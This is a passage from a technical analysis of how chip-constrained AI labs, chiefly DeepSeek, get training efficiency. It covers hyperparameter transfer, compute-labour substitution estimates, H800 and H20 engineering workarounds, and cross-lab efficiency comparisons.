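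Kaplan's rule for dividing up compute is the best-known failure of this method. Kaplan and his colleagues fitted a smooth trend over many runs, but how they counted parameters and the fixed length of their warm-up (the early phase in which the learning rate rises) distorted the results of their smallest models most.

A loss curve may also fail to predict the ability that matters. *Signal and Noise* (2025) points out that on some benchmarks, models do no better than chance until they are trained with a lot of compute. MiniMax had a similar problem with linear attention, whose weakness in multi-hop reasoning didn't show up in its small models. Lourie and colleagues argue that two models with the same loss have the same abilities if they were trained on the same data. Loss would then be enough to judge changes in design, but they don't extend the argument to changes in the data.

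### Carrying settings from a small model to a large one

Much of the dispute over Muon showed that even the right method can fail if the large run uses poor settings. Hyperparameter transfer avoids tuning the large model by using rules for how each setting should change with size. The learning-rate rule that Qiu and colleagues used for Muon comes from the best-known set of these rules, maximal update parametrisation.

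Each output of a layer is a weighted sum of $n$ inputs, where $n$ is the width. AdamW moves every weight by about the learning rate $\eta$, and these moves tend to push the sum in the same direction, so the output changes by about $n\eta$. Keeping that change the same size at every width requires $\eta \propto 1/n$. If the best rate at a width of 256 is 0.004, the rule gives 0.00025 at a width of 4,096. A lab that kept the rate at 0.004 would make the changes in output 16 times too large. Muon already controls the size of each update to a matrix, so its learning rate stays the same when a square matrix grows.

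*Towards Guided Descent* (2025) reports that the original experiments tuned a 40-million-parameter model and transferred its settings to one with 6.7 billion, at 7% of the cost of pre-training the larger model. But the rules do not guarantee a good batch size or account for a longer training run, and labs usually change both the batch size and the length of the run when they get more chips. With 50 times the compute, a model built by Chinchilla's rule has about seven times as many parameters. If it keeps its proportions, it is about 1.9 times as wide and as deep.

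In *Weight Scale Rebalancing* (2026), researchers tuned a small image classifier and used the width rules to set the learning rate for larger ones. This worked for models of similar depth, but in a much deeper model, accuracy stalled partway through training and ended lower, apparently because the steps were too large for the deep part of the network. *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration* (2025) extends the rules to changes in depth, batch size and training duration, and applies them to a model with 7.2 billion parameters trained on 143 billion tokens. It also reports that learning rates tuned on models that are too small are not the best for larger ones.

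Finite width also causes errors, because the theory describes infinitely wide networks. Qiu and colleagues found that for some optimizers, the best learning rate still shifted as networks of realistic width got wider. They reduced this shift by processing large matrices in blocks or by directly limiting the size of each update.

Ant Group instead fitted curves to the best settings. Its rules lower the learning rate from 0.000336 for its smallest Ling 2.0 model to 0.000186 for Ling-1T and make the batch about four times larger. To derive these rules, Ant Group searched only up to $3 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP, about one twenty-thousandth of Ling-1T's compute, and counted settings as near-optimal if their loss was within 0.25% of the best. By Qiu and colleagues' conversion, a 0.25% difference in loss is equivalent to about 5% of the compute, so near-optimal settings could still mask a small efficiency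 gain.

Lourie and colleagues are more optimistic because they found that larger models tolerate a wider range of settings. But their largest model had 268 million parameters, and their margin of 0.1 bits per character is about 20 times the advantage Xin measured for the modified Muon after separate tuning. So a large model may be easy to train reasonably well but still hard to tune precisely enough to keep a small gain.

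### Can more researchers make up for fewer experiments?

A lab with few chips might compensate by hiring people who choose and design experiments better. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated how far AI labs can replace research compute with labour. They mainly wanted to know whether AI systems could speed up AI research without more chips, but a lab with few chips faces much the same constraint.

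They used 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Their measure is the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, which describes how strongly labs shift between compute and staff when the relative price changes. Above 1, the two are substitutes, and plenty of one can largely make up for a shortage of the other. Below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer one limits progress. The basic equation is

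$$\ln\frac{K_{\text{res}}}{H} = \sigma \ln\frac{w}{r} + \text{constant}$$

where $K_{\text{res}}$ is research compute, $H$ the number of staff, $w$ their wage and $r$ the price of compute. The estimate for $\sigma$ is 2.58, which makes labour a good substitute for compute.

But an experiment that informed the design of GPT-2 may say little about a much larger model. Whitfill and Wu's alternative version therefore measures research compute by the number of experiments near the size of the current largest models that it could pay for. That adds a term for training compute, $K_{\text{train}}$:

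$$\ln\frac{K_{\text{res}}}{H} = \sigma \ln\frac{w}{r} + (1-\sigma)\ln K_{\text{train}} + \text{constant}$$

The estimate is now −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

Price trends explain the reversal. As compute became much cheaper relative to researchers, labs shifted their spending towards it, as they would if the two were substitutes. But the largest models grew so fast that the price of one near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. Labs still spent a growing share of their money on experiments, which suggests that they couldn't replace experiments with more researchers.

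Neither estimate is reliable enough to settle the question. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they set it at a third of training compute for every lab and year, based on a 2024 news report about OpenAI. As they acknowledge, this assumes that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed. It also puts training compute on both sides of the second equation, which leaves little for wages and prices to explain and makes an estimate near zero more likely. The first estimate fell to 0.89, just below the line between substitutes and complements, when they calculated compute prices differently. In 2026, Cunningham and colleagues still treated experimental compute as a possible bottleneck but had no firmer estimate.

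A value near 2.58 would mean that a lab with few chips but a large, skilled staff could keep finding methods for clusters it doesn't yet have. With a value near zero, the number of informative experiments its chips can run would limit its discoveries. Even then, better extrapolation would help, because a lab that can trust tests at a thousandth of full size gets ten times as many useful experiments from the same chips as a rival that needs tests at a hundredth.

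## What techniques built for restricted chips are worth on full-specification clusters

Most of the gains covered so far reduce the number of operations that training takes on any chip. Labs short of chips also try to get more out of the particular chips they have, and some of that work might be useless on better ones. The best-documented case is DeepSeek-V3, trained on 2,048 H800s. Most of its engineering is just as useful on the H100 and H200, because it deals with weaknesses that those chips share. Much of it becomes unnecessary on Nvidia's newer rack-scale systems, which connect 72 chips as closely as older servers connect eight.

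### What the H800 lacked

The H800 matches the H100 in 16-bit arithmetic and in memory, but its NVLink, the connection between chips in the same server, carries only 200 gigabytes per second in each direction, compared with 450 on the H100. In practice, DeepSeek could use about 160 of the 200, according to its engineers Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025) in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*.

Data bound for a chip in another server travels over a separate network, InfiniBand, at 50 gigabytes per second per chip, or about 40 in practice. The export version of the chip has the same network speed. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), a technical report from Nvidia, also gives 50 gigabytes per second as an example speed for a link between servers. NVLink is therefore about nine times as fast as the network on an H100 and about four times as fast on an H800. For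 a model whose traffic is mostly between servers, the H800 is hardly worse than the H100.

DeepSeek's most direct response to the slower NVLink was to avoid tensor parallelism during training. This technique splits each matrix multiplication among several chips, which must then exchange results within every layer. DeepSeek could avoid it because it saved memory in other ways, for example by recomputing some intermediate results instead of storing them. On H100s, avoiding tensor parallelism is optional. Nvidia's best setup for training the same model splits the attention layers between pairs of H100s to save memory, but does not split them on the GB200, which has 192 gigabytes of memory compared with the H100's 80.

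### Sending each token to at most four servers

In most layers of DeepSeek-V3, the router sends every token to eight of 256 experts. DeepSeek spread these experts over 64 chips in eight servers, four to a chip. A token whose eight experts are all in different servers has to cross the slow network eight times.

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes two ways of reducing this traffic. When several of a token's experts are in the same server, the token crosses the network once, and NVLink then carries copies to the right chips. DeepSeek also limited each token to experts in at most four servers. The router adds up the two highest expert scores in each server, keeps the four servers with the largest sums and picks the token's eight experts from those.

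Suppose each chip has 4,096 tokens to send and the router picks experts at random. Each token is 7,168 one-byte numbers, so one copy of a chip's tokens is 29 megabytes.

| Method | Network copies per token | Data sent per chip | Time at 40 gigabytes per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| One copy for each expert | 8 | 235 MB | 5.9 ms |
| One copy for each server, any servers | 5.3 on average | 155 MB | 3.9 ms |
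| One copy for each server, at most four | 4 | 117 MB | 2.9 ms |

These figures do not account for some experts being in the token's own server. Forwarding the copies over NVLink takes up to 1.5 milliseconds on an H800, but this adds almost no time because the network is still sending. The four-server limit alone saves about a quarter of the time.

How much the limit saves depends on how fast NVLink is compared with the network. Let $t$ be the time to send one copy over the network, $M$ the number of servers each token reaches and $r$ the speed of NVLink divided by the speed of the network. If forwarding and sending overlap completely, the exchange takes

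$$T = t \times \max\left(M, \frac{8}{r}\right)$$

With $M = 4$, the network is the bottleneck whenever $r$ is above 2. The ratio $r$ is about 4 for the H800 and 9 for the H100, so the limit saves the same quarter on both. The saving shrinks when $r$ falls below 2 and disappears below about 1.5, because forwarding then takes longer than the network transfers even without the limit.

Faster NVLink does allow a design that sends each token to more experts. DeepSeek calculated that its H800s could have sent each token to 13 experts instead of eight without increasing communication time. If H100s achieve the same share of their rated NVLink speed, the number rises to about 29, although the additional experts would also require more computation.

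In Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, NVLink connects all 72 chips in a rack at 900 gigabytes per second in each direction. The 64 chips that hold the experts fit in one rack, so tokens never cross the slow network and the limit saves nothing. Sending all eight copies takes about 0.3 milliseconds.

The rule could still do harm, because it stops some tokens from reaching their best experts. If routers chose experts at random, it would change the selection for roughly four tokens in five. Real routers don't choose at random, and the rule favours servers with high-scoring experts, so the harm is probably much smaller than that figure suggests. DeepSeek says it tested the effect on accuracy in small models before adopting the rule. But *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the company removed the rule in its next main model and redesigned how it divides work among chips to keep training efficient.

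A lab whose chips have more memory may be able to keep a layer's experts inside one server. SK Telecom did this when training A.X K1 on H200s. According to the *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026), spreading the experts over eight chips and dividing the layers among 16 groups of chips raised throughput by 174%. The report warns that the baseline reflects the limits of SK Telecom's network, so other clusters might gain less. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the same arrangement on 512 B200s. The four-server limit has no purpose in such a cluster, even though each server still holds only eight chips.

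### Hiding the exchange behind arithmetic

Even after these savings, DeepSeek's chips spent about as long exchanging tokens as doing arithmetic. Its training schedule, DualPipe, therefore pairs two batches of text at different stages. While the chips do arithmetic for one batch, they exchange tokens for the other. If each job takes a second, doing both takes about one second instead of two.

On these chips, the processors that do the arithmetic also manage the data exchange. The H800 has 132 of them, called streaming multiprocessors. DeepSeek set aside 20, or 15%, to pass data between the network and NVLink and to add up the results coming back from the experts. In its report, the company asked chip makers for separate hardware to do this.

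Like DeepSeek, Nvidia gives up some computing capacity for communication, even on unrestricted H100s. Its setup for training DeepSeek-V3 on those chips uses DeepEP, the communication library that DeepSeek published, and also gives it 20 processors per chip, which Nvidia found makes matrix multiplication about 20% less efficient. Exchanging data between chips still took 30 to 40% of each training step, until a schedule similar to DualPipe cut the share that didn't overlap with computation to below 5%.

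On the H100, hiding the exchange is worth the slower matrix multiplication. If a training step takes 100 milliseconds and the exchange accounts for 35 of them, hiding it removes most of the 35. Matrix multiplication accounts for just under half of DeepSeek-V3's running time, so slowing it by 20% adds around ten milliseconds. The step then takes about 80 milliseconds.

DualPipe's overlap of computation and communication has held up better than its two-way schedule, which feeds text into both ends of the chain of chips and so requires two copies of the model's parameters. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) notes that the two-way feeding turned out to be unnecessary. Nvidia gets the same overlap from a more conventional schedule with one copy.

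Nvidia leaves the overlap of communication and computation switched off on GB200 racks. With the same Nvidia software, sending tokens to experts on 64 chips takes 4.6 milliseconds on H100s and under 0.7 milliseconds on GB200s. The main delay on GB200s is now the CPU, which can't issue instructions to each chip fast enough. Nvidia reduces this delay by recording sequences of operations and replaying each with a single command. A lab that kept its H800 schedule on these racks would tie up memory and lose some arithmetic speed to hide a network delay that had mostly gone, and the CPU delay would remain.

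However, better links don't free all the processors reserved for communication. In A.X K2's training run, 24 to 32 processors on each B200 handled the exchange of data between chips, even though the traffic never left the eight-chip server.

### Eight-bit training and its correction

DeepSeek did most of V3's matrix multiplication with 8-bit numbers, which the H800 can in theory process twice as fast as 16-bit ones. Eight bits can represent only a narrow range of values, so scaling a set of numbers to fit one very large value can leave the small ones badly rounded. DeepSeek reduced these rounding errors by using a separate scaling factor for each group of 128 activations (the intermediate results for a token) and each 128-by-128 block of parameters.

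The H800 also introduced errors, because multiplying matrices means adding up thousands of products and the chip's fast arithmetic units keep only about 14 bits of precision while they add. In a test with 4,096 products per sum, the largest error was nearly 2%. DeepSeek corrected this by moving the running total to slower, more precise units after every 128 products. One group of threads could do this while another kept multiplying, so the chip lost little speed.

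In two test models trained on about a trillion tokens each, the final loss with 8-bit training stayed within 0.25% of the loss with 16-bit training, which DeepSeek considers normal variation between runs. By Qiu and colleagues' conversion, a difference of that size is equivalent to about 5% of the compute. Nvidia puts the speed gain from 8-bit training of large mixture-of-experts models at 10 to 25%, so the method is a net gain even in the worst case.

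The low-precision addition affects all Hopper chips, including the H100 and H200, and is not a result of export rules. DeepSeek's correction is therefore as useful on those chips as on the H800. Nvidia now recommends the same block sizes for Hopper chips, and cites DeepSeek-V3, MiniMax-M2 and Ant Group's Ling 2.0 as proof that they work at scale.

Blackwell, the next generation, applies the scaling factors in hardware, to groups of 32 numbers instead of 128. DeepSeek had asked for such hardware support. Scaling numbers in small groups therefore carries over, but code that explicitly moves totals between units would waste time on a Blackwell chip. Nvidia trained DeepSeek-V3 on GB200s 22% faster with the new 8-bit format than with 16-bit numbers.

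### Latent attention and the speed of generating text

Latent attention saves memory, which is as scarce on the H100 as on the H800. For each earlier token, DeepSeek-V3 stores 512 numbers for compressed content and 64 for position in each of its 61 layers. At two bytes per number, that is 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 516 kilobytes for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. A conversation of 131,072 tokens would therefore take up 9 gigabytes with DeepSeek-V3 and 68 gigabytes with Llama, and the latter would fill most of an H100's memory.

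A chip with more memory can hold more or longer conversations with either design, and latent attention keeps its sevenfold advantage. DeepSeek's later V4 also merges the records of neighbouring tokens, and at a million tokens it needs a tenth of the memory V3.2 needed. A lab has to choose such a design before training, because the stored format is part of the model.

Full-specification racks offer their largest benefit when a model generates text, as it does for users and during reinforcement learning. Zhao and colleagues estimate that if communication were the only limit, DeepSeek-V3 could generate at most about 67 tokens per second for one conversation over a network of 50 gigabytes per second, and about 1,200 over the 900 gigabytes per second of a GB200 rack. They stress that the second figure is theoretical. Both figures are also for a single conversation, while a chip serves many at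 once. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) gives DeepSeek's average output as 1,850 tokens per second for each H800.

### DeepSeek-V3 on restricted and unrestricted chips

Nvidia has trained DeepSeek-V3's design on its own hardware, so chips can be compared on the same model. The H800 figure below comes from DeepSeek's measurement of 272.8 billion tokens a day on 2,048 chips.

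| Chip | Number of chips | Number format | Tokens per second per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| H800 (DeepSeek) | 2,048 | 8-bit | 1,540 |
| H100 (Nvidia) | 1,024 | 8-bit | 1,412 |
| GB200 (Nvidia) | 256 | 16-bit | 3,298 |
| GB200 (Nvidia) | 256 | 8-bit | 4,020 |
| GB300 (Nvidia) | 256 | 8-bit | 4,730 |

DeepSeek's restricted chips each processed 9% more text than Nvidia's unrestricted H100s. The software and settings differed, and Nvidia describes its results as a snapshot that further work will improve. Still, Nvidia forced the router to spread tokens evenly among the experts, which makes a run faster, and it had half as many chips to synchronize. If slower NVLink had held DeepSeek's chips back much, the H100s should have processed far more text per chip than they did.

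DeepSeek reports a utilisation (useful arithmetic as a share of rated speed) of 43.7%, or 38.9% if it leaves out attention comparisons that the software can skip. Nvidia's H100 run works out at about 37%. All three figures are relative to the chips' rated 16-bit speed, even though most of the arithmetic was 8-bit, so they overstate how close the chips came to their limit. SK Telecom's H200s reached 261 trillion operations per second, or 26%, after the change that nearly tripled their speed. The models differ, but good engineering on H800s can beat weaker engineering on better chips.

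For a lab that replaces its H800s, the techniques sort as follows.

| Technique | Eight-chip servers of H100s or H200s | Racks of 72 GB200s |
|---|---|---|
| At most four servers per token | keeps its value if experts span several servers | saves nothing and may cost quality |
| Processors reserved for communication | still necessary | the old allocation may waste arithmetic |
| Exchange hidden behind arithmetic | keeps its value | mostly unnecessary, and uses memory |
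| Separate scaling factors for small blocks | keeps its value | keeps its value, with smaller blocks in hardware |
| More precise addition by hand | keeps its value | unnecessary, and costs speed |
| Latent attention | keeps its value | keeps its value |
| No tensor parallelism | optional | unnecessary for this model anyway |

The middle column matters most for Chinese labs now, because the H200 is the most advanced chip that US rules have let them apply to buy. A lab in DeepSeek's position could run its H800 code on H200s with few changes and should expect roughly the same training speed per chip, with some benefit from the larger memory. With GB200s, training would be about 2.6 times as fast per chip, mostly because the GB200's rated 16-bit speed is about 2.5 times the H800's. The lab would have to rewrite much of its communication code to get that speedup.

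These results also change the conclusion from the earlier example of a lab that made its H800s 1.5 times as productive by working around slow links. If the slow links were those between servers, the workaround would also make H100s or H200s 1.5 times as productive, and it would stop helping only on rack-scale systems. None of this engineering adds to the compute-equivalent gain on any of these chips, apart from any small effect of the routing limit, 8-bit rounding or latent attention.

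### Filling 100,000 chips

Moving to a large full-specification cluster changes the number of chips as well as their quality, and DeepSeek tuned its schedule for about 2,000 chips. It divided V3's layers into 16 stages, one per chip, so the 2,048 chips formed 128 pipelines. Each training step contained 15,360 sequences of 4,096 tokens, or 120 sequences per pipeline. At the start of a step, some chips wait for the first sequences to reach them, and at the end some run out of work before the others finish. This idle time took up 2.1 seconds of a 19.9-second step, or about 10%.

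With the same layout, 100,000 chips would form 6,250 pipelines, and each would get two or three sequences per step. A 16-stage pipeline with so little work leaves its chips idle more than four-fifths of the time. Even a step of 100 million tokens, at which Khona and colleagues found Muon still worked well, would give each pipeline only about four sequences. The lab would have to split individual sequences among chips, use much larger steps or train a much bigger model. It would probably want a bigger model anyway, but it would have to redesign the schedule even if every new chip were an H800.

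The network has a similar limit. DeepSeek built a two-layer network divided into eight separate planes, one for each chip in a server. Training ran as fast on it as on a conventional single-plane network. Zhao and colleagues say the design can connect up to 16,384 chips, but that "policy and regulatory constraints" left them with just over 2,000. They estimate that it costs $4,390 per chip, compared with $7,500 for a conventional three-layer network, which they list as connecting up to 65,536 chips. A lab could therefore expand DeepSeek's network eightfold without losing the saving, but a single cluster of 100,000 chips would need another design.

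DeepSeek's method of overlapping communication with computation should carry over better to larger clusters. DeepSeek argues that it works at any scale as long as the ratio of computation to communication stays constant. Adding more copies of the same 64-chip expert group doesn't change that ratio, although the copies still have to average their gradients after each step.

### Designs for the H20

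The H20 has fast links and slow arithmetic, the reverse of the H800. Its memory runs at about 4 terabytes per second, slightly faster than the H100's 3.35.

Communication is rarely a problem on such a chip. DeepSeek worked out when it can hide all of the exchange in V4-Pro's expert layers. Each time a token visits an expert, the chips perform $6hd$ operations and exchange $3h$ bytes, where $h$ is the width of the model and $d$ the width of the expert. The exchange can stay hidden if

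$$\frac{\text{operations per second}}{\text{bytes per second}} \le \frac{6hd}{3h} = 2d = 6{,}144$$

Applying this to the chips' rated 8-bit speeds, which are double their 16-bit speeds, gives the link speed that each one needs.

| Chip | Link speed needed, gigabytes per second | NVLink, one direction | Network between servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| H800 | 322 | 200 | 50 |
| H100 | 322 | 450 | 50 |
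| H20 | 48 | 450 | 50 |

Real chips run well below their rated speed, and sending one copy per server reduces network traffic, so H800s and H100s can do better than the table implies. But an H20 could hide the whole exchange over the ordinary network behind its computation, even when running at its full rated speed. A lab that had only used H20s would have little reason to develop DeepSeek's communication techniques.

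A lab training on H20s would need techniques for reducing communication delays as soon as it got H200s. Suppose an H100-style training step spends 65 milliseconds on arithmetic and 35 on exchanging data. On an H20, the arithmetic would take about 435 milliseconds and the exchange still 35, or 7% of the total. Moving to H200s would make the arithmetic 6.7 times faster but training only 4.7 times faster, because the exchange would take as long as before. The lab could recover much of the difference by adopting DeepEP and a suitable schedule, both of which are public.

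Latent attention shows that a technique can help on one restricted chip and slow down another. To generate a token, a model reads its record of every earlier token and does some arithmetic on it, and the slower of these two jobs sets the pace. In each layer, DeepSeek-V3 reads 1,152 bytes per earlier token and performs about 279,000 operations. Llama 3.1 405B, which uses a more conventional form of attention, reads 4,096 bytes and performs about 66,000. At the chips' rated 16-bit speeds, the time per earlier token in each layer is:

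| Form of attention | H800 or H100 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| Latent (DeepSeek-V3) | 0.34 nanoseconds | 1.88 nanoseconds |
| Conventional (Llama 3.1 405B) | 1.22 nanoseconds | 1.02 nanoseconds |

Rated chip speeds imply that latent attention is more than three times as fast as conventional attention on an H800 but takes nearly twice as long on an H20, though it saves the same amount of memory on both. Software that falls short of those rated speeds could narrow either gap. A lab that chose its attention method by measuring speed on H20s could easily make the wrong choice for H200s.

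### Designs for Huawei's Ascend

Huawei's Ascend chips resemble the H800 but are more lopsided. Their arithmetic is fast compared with both their memory and the links between them, according to *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025), a report on one of Huawei's models. Huawei's engineers simulated the training speed of several model shapes and chose a wide one. Doubling a model's width doubles the data that the chips exchange per token, but it roughly quadruples the arithmetic if the experts widen in proportion. A wider model therefore gives the chips more arithmetic to do while data is in transit.

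That property does no harm on an Nvidia chip. But Huawei chose the shape for its speed on one kind of hardware, and a lab can't change it without training a new model. The same is true of *Pangu Pro MoE* (2025), a smaller model with 72 billion parameters, 16.5 billion of them active. Huawei compared candidates with 60 to 80 billion parameters and picked the one that performed best in simulations of two Ascend products. Another candidate might have been faster on H200s.

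Pangu Pro also restricts its router, but differently from DeepSeek-V3. It divides the experts into groups and makes each token use the same number from every group, so that chips holding different groups get equal amounts of work. *TerraceMoE* (2026) explains that an equal quota by itself sends every token to every group. That helps when uneven loads are the main problem, but on eight-chip Nvidia servers that each hold one group, it would maximize network traffic. A limit like DeepSeek's reduces the traffic but leaves the groups with uneven amounts of work.

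DeepSeek's later work depends less on a single supplier. For V4, it combined the token exchange and the arithmetic of an expert layer into one program that handles the experts in small batches, starting on each batch as soon as its tokens arrive. DeepSeek tested the method on Nvidia and Ascend chips, which each need their own low-level program, and measured speedups of 1.5 to 1.73 times in ordinary use of the model and up to 1.96 times when generating text for reinforcement learning. It published the code for the Nvidia version.

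V4's design has also moved between chips unchanged. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes further training of the smaller V4 model on Ascend chips through two software packages, without changes to the network or the training objective. *Long-VITA* (2025) is a precedent for a lab moving the other way, since its developers first wrote their training and inference code for Ascend and then transferred it to Nvidia-style GPUs. The transfer was probably easier because their Ascend software was adapted from Megatron, Nvidia's training library.

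Neither report estimates the cost of the work. Moving to Nvidia chips should be easier than moving away from them, because Nvidia's software is more mature. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026), a field study of running models on Ascend, lists missing operations, fragile ways of dividing work among chips, numerical faults and what it calls a "portability tax". A lab that leaves Ascend escapes many of these problems, but its workarounds for them no longer have any use.

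AI may also make the rewriting easier. *ForgeTrain* (2026) describes training software that AI systems developed for both H100s and Ascend chips. The project counts arithmetic the same way on both, so its utilisation figures share one definition, but the models differ in shape. Attention comparisons make up 26.5% of the arithmetic in the 130-million-parameter model run on Ascend, and 18.8% in the 500-million-parameter model run on H100s. A difference in utilisation between those two runs could therefore come from the models as well as the chips. Both models are more than a thousand times smaller than DeepSeek-V3, and small models avoid most of the communication problems that make code for large clusters hard to move.

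## How much of chip-poor labs' efficiency comes from data, distillation and shared methods?

In May 2026, Azeem Azhar and Hannah Petrovic estimated that Chinese labs get 4 to 7 times as much capability from each unit of compute as scaling laws predict. A large cluster could multiply this gain if it comes from the labs' own better algorithms, but new chips would add less of an advantage if it comes from methods that everyone uses, from distilling a rival's model, or from training text that will run short.

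### How the 4-to-7-times figure works

Azhar and Petrovic, who write the newsletter Exponential View, joined a group that visited 14 Chinese AI and robotics companies in a week. PulseAugur's *China's AI labs boost efficiency amid US chip export controls* lists the resulting essay as *Inside the Chinese AI labs where America's AI controls created its toughest competition*. Huxiu published a Chinese translation, *中国AI，或许正在重演丰田逆袭底特律的剧本* (2026) ("Chinese AI may be replaying Toyota's comeback against Detroit").

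They estimate that the United States had three times as much usable AI compute as China in 2023 and nearly eight times as much by early 2026. That put Chinese labs roughly where American labs had been two years earlier. They assume that half of China's compute serves users, which leaves about as much for training as American labs had in mid-2023. They argue that if Chinese labs used the same methods as American labs, Chinese models should be at least two years behind. DeepSeek puts the actual lag at three to six months, and CAISI, a US government centre that tests AI models, puts it at eight months.

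A short calculation with these inputs comes close to their result. Suppose American compute grew eightfold in two years, and Chinese models match American ones from eight or three months earlier. Those American models then had this many times as much compute behind them:

$$8^{(24-8)/24} = 4.0 \qquad\text{or}\qquad 8^{(24-3)/24} = 6.2$$

The calculation assumes that both countries use the same share of their compute for training. Epoch AI finds an average lag of seven months since 2023, which gives 4.4x. The shortest lag it finds, four months, gives 5.7x, and the longest, 14 months, gives 2.4x.

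The prediction of a two-year lag assumes that training efficiency stays constant. But a Chinese lab in late 2025 had the American compute of two years earlier and two years' worth of newer methods. If American compute grows by a factor $g$ each year, methods improve by a factor $h$, and both countries always have the same methods, the expected lag in months is

$$24 \times \frac{\ln g}{\ln g + \ln h}$$

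Setting $g = 2.83$, which is eightfold growth in two years, gives the second column below. The other columns show how much better Chinese methods would have to be than American methods of the same date.

| Yearly improvement in methods | Expected lag with equal methods | Chinese advantage if the lag is 8 months | If it is 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 24 months | 4.0x | 6.2x |
| 3x | 12 months | 1.9x | 4.7x |
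| 10x | 7 months | 0.9x | 3.5x |

If methods improve tenfold a year, the best guess in Epoch AI's survey, labs with ordinary methods and old hardware would be expected to lag by about eight months. If methods improve threefold a year, Chinese labs would need methods two to five times as good as ordinary ones to keep the lag that short.

National totals are also a poor guide to how much compute one lab uses to train one model. Five companies dominate training compute in the United States, while China's smaller supply is split among many more, so the best Chinese labs could be more efficient than the estimate implies. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares individual models and puts DeepSeek-R1 at $4 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP and OpenAI's o1 at ten times as much, though the o1 figure is speculative. The measured lag could be too short, because developers can train models to do well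 on particular benchmarks, as Azhar and Petrovic acknowledge.

### Developers' efficiency in 809 models

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, estimated each developer's efficiency from 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, and fitted the equation

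$$\ln\frac{y}{1-y} = \beta_0 + 0.789\,\log_{10} C + \delta + \nu + \varepsilon$$

Here $y$ is the score corrected for guessing, $C$ is training compute, $\delta$ is the progress shared by all developers in a given period, $\nu$ is the developer's own advantage, and $\varepsilon$ is the remainder for the individual model. A developer advantage of $\nu$ has the same effect as multiplying compute by $10^{\nu/0.789}$. DeepSeek's $\nu$ of 0.282 makes it 2.3 times as efficient as the small developers used as the baseline. The table gives the same conversion for all ten major developers.

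| Developer | Efficiency relative to small developers |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 2.3x |
| Meta | 4.8x |
| Google | 6.2x |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 7.0x |
| Anthropic | 8.7x |
| OpenAI | 10x |
| xAI | 13x |
| 01.AI | 23x |
| Microsoft | 60.5x |
| Nvidia | 61x |

DeepSeek comes last in the table, and the other two Chinese developers, Qwen and 01.AI, are far apart. The table shows no sign of an efficiency advantage common to Chinese labs.

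However, DeepSeek's factor is almost certainly too low. Mertens and colleagues multiply parameters by tokens to calculate compute, and they put DeepSeek-V3 at $10^{25.8}$ FLOP. That figure matches a calculation using all 671 billion parameters, but each token uses only 37 billion, so the real figure is about $3.3 \times 10^{24}$, or 18 times less. The regression therefore leaves out the whole saving from mixture of experts for this model. The estimated factor is also imprecise, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.6x to 8x.

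Even an accurate efficiency factor would not show where the efficiency came from. What Mertens and colleagues call "secret sauce" includes good datasets, teacher models, fine-tuning and engineering skill as well as better algorithms. Efficiency also varies among models from the same company. After allowing for date and compute, a model at the 90th percentile is 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th, so one impressive model is weak evidence of how good a lab's methods are in general.

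Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90% of the strongest models' performance to compute. The share is 77% for Llama 2 70B, the best model in their first period, and 88% for GPT-4.5, the best model in their last period. They put GPT-4.5's training compute at $10^{27.6}$ FLOP, using an outside estimate that they call very uncertain. That estimate is about eight times what Mohri and colleagues assumed for the largest pre-training runs. If GPT-4.5 used only an eighth as much compute, scaling would still account for most of its lead over Llama 2.

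The result is much weaker for DeepSeek-V3, which becomes the best model when Mertens and colleagues drop the uncertain estimates as a check. V3 scores 73.2%, against 30.2% for Llama 2. That is a rise of 1.8 on the regression's logarithmic scale, and they attribute 1.5 of it to compute. If the coefficient stays the same, using the correct compute for V3 reduces compute's contribution to about 0.5. Better methods and data would then explain most of the improvement in V3, the best-known model from a chip-poor lab.

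### From small models to large ones

Microsoft's factor of 60.5 shows why an efficiency advantage in small models may not carry over to large ones. When Mertens and colleagues split the major developers' models into a smaller and a larger half, their coefficients imply that Microsoft was about 20 times as efficient as DeepSeek among the small models but only 1.3 times among the large ones. Microsoft is known for its small Phi models, which it trained largely on synthetic text written by other models. A small model can learn from a much stronger one, but a developer's largest model may have no stronger model to learn from.

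Mertens and colleagues suggest two other reasons: developers can more easily repeat and refine experiments on small models, and a large proportional saving on a small run is still a small amount of compute. They found that developers of larger models tended to have lower efficiency factors, but the relationship was not statistically significant.

Some differences between developers instead grow with model size. By the same coefficients, DeepSeek is 1.8 times as efficient as Meta among small models and 7.4 times as efficient among large ones, even though DeepSeek-V3's compute is overstated. These comparisons are suggestive at best, because each half contains only 61 models and a lab's large models may be newer than its small ones.

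The team also checked whether the benefit of extra compute had changed over time, as it would if new methods made the scaling curve steeper. The coefficient on compute rose from 0.64 in the first period to 0.80 in the last. The standard error of the change was 0.19, so the data are compatible with either no change in the curve's slope or a considerable steepening.

The dataset ends before most of the models used in Azhar and Petrovic's estimate came out. It also excludes reasoning models, because Mertens and colleagues had no figures for the compute these models use while answering. MMLU-Pro does not measure how well a model writes software over many hours or uses tools, both of which are now major goals of training.

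### Methods that everyone can read

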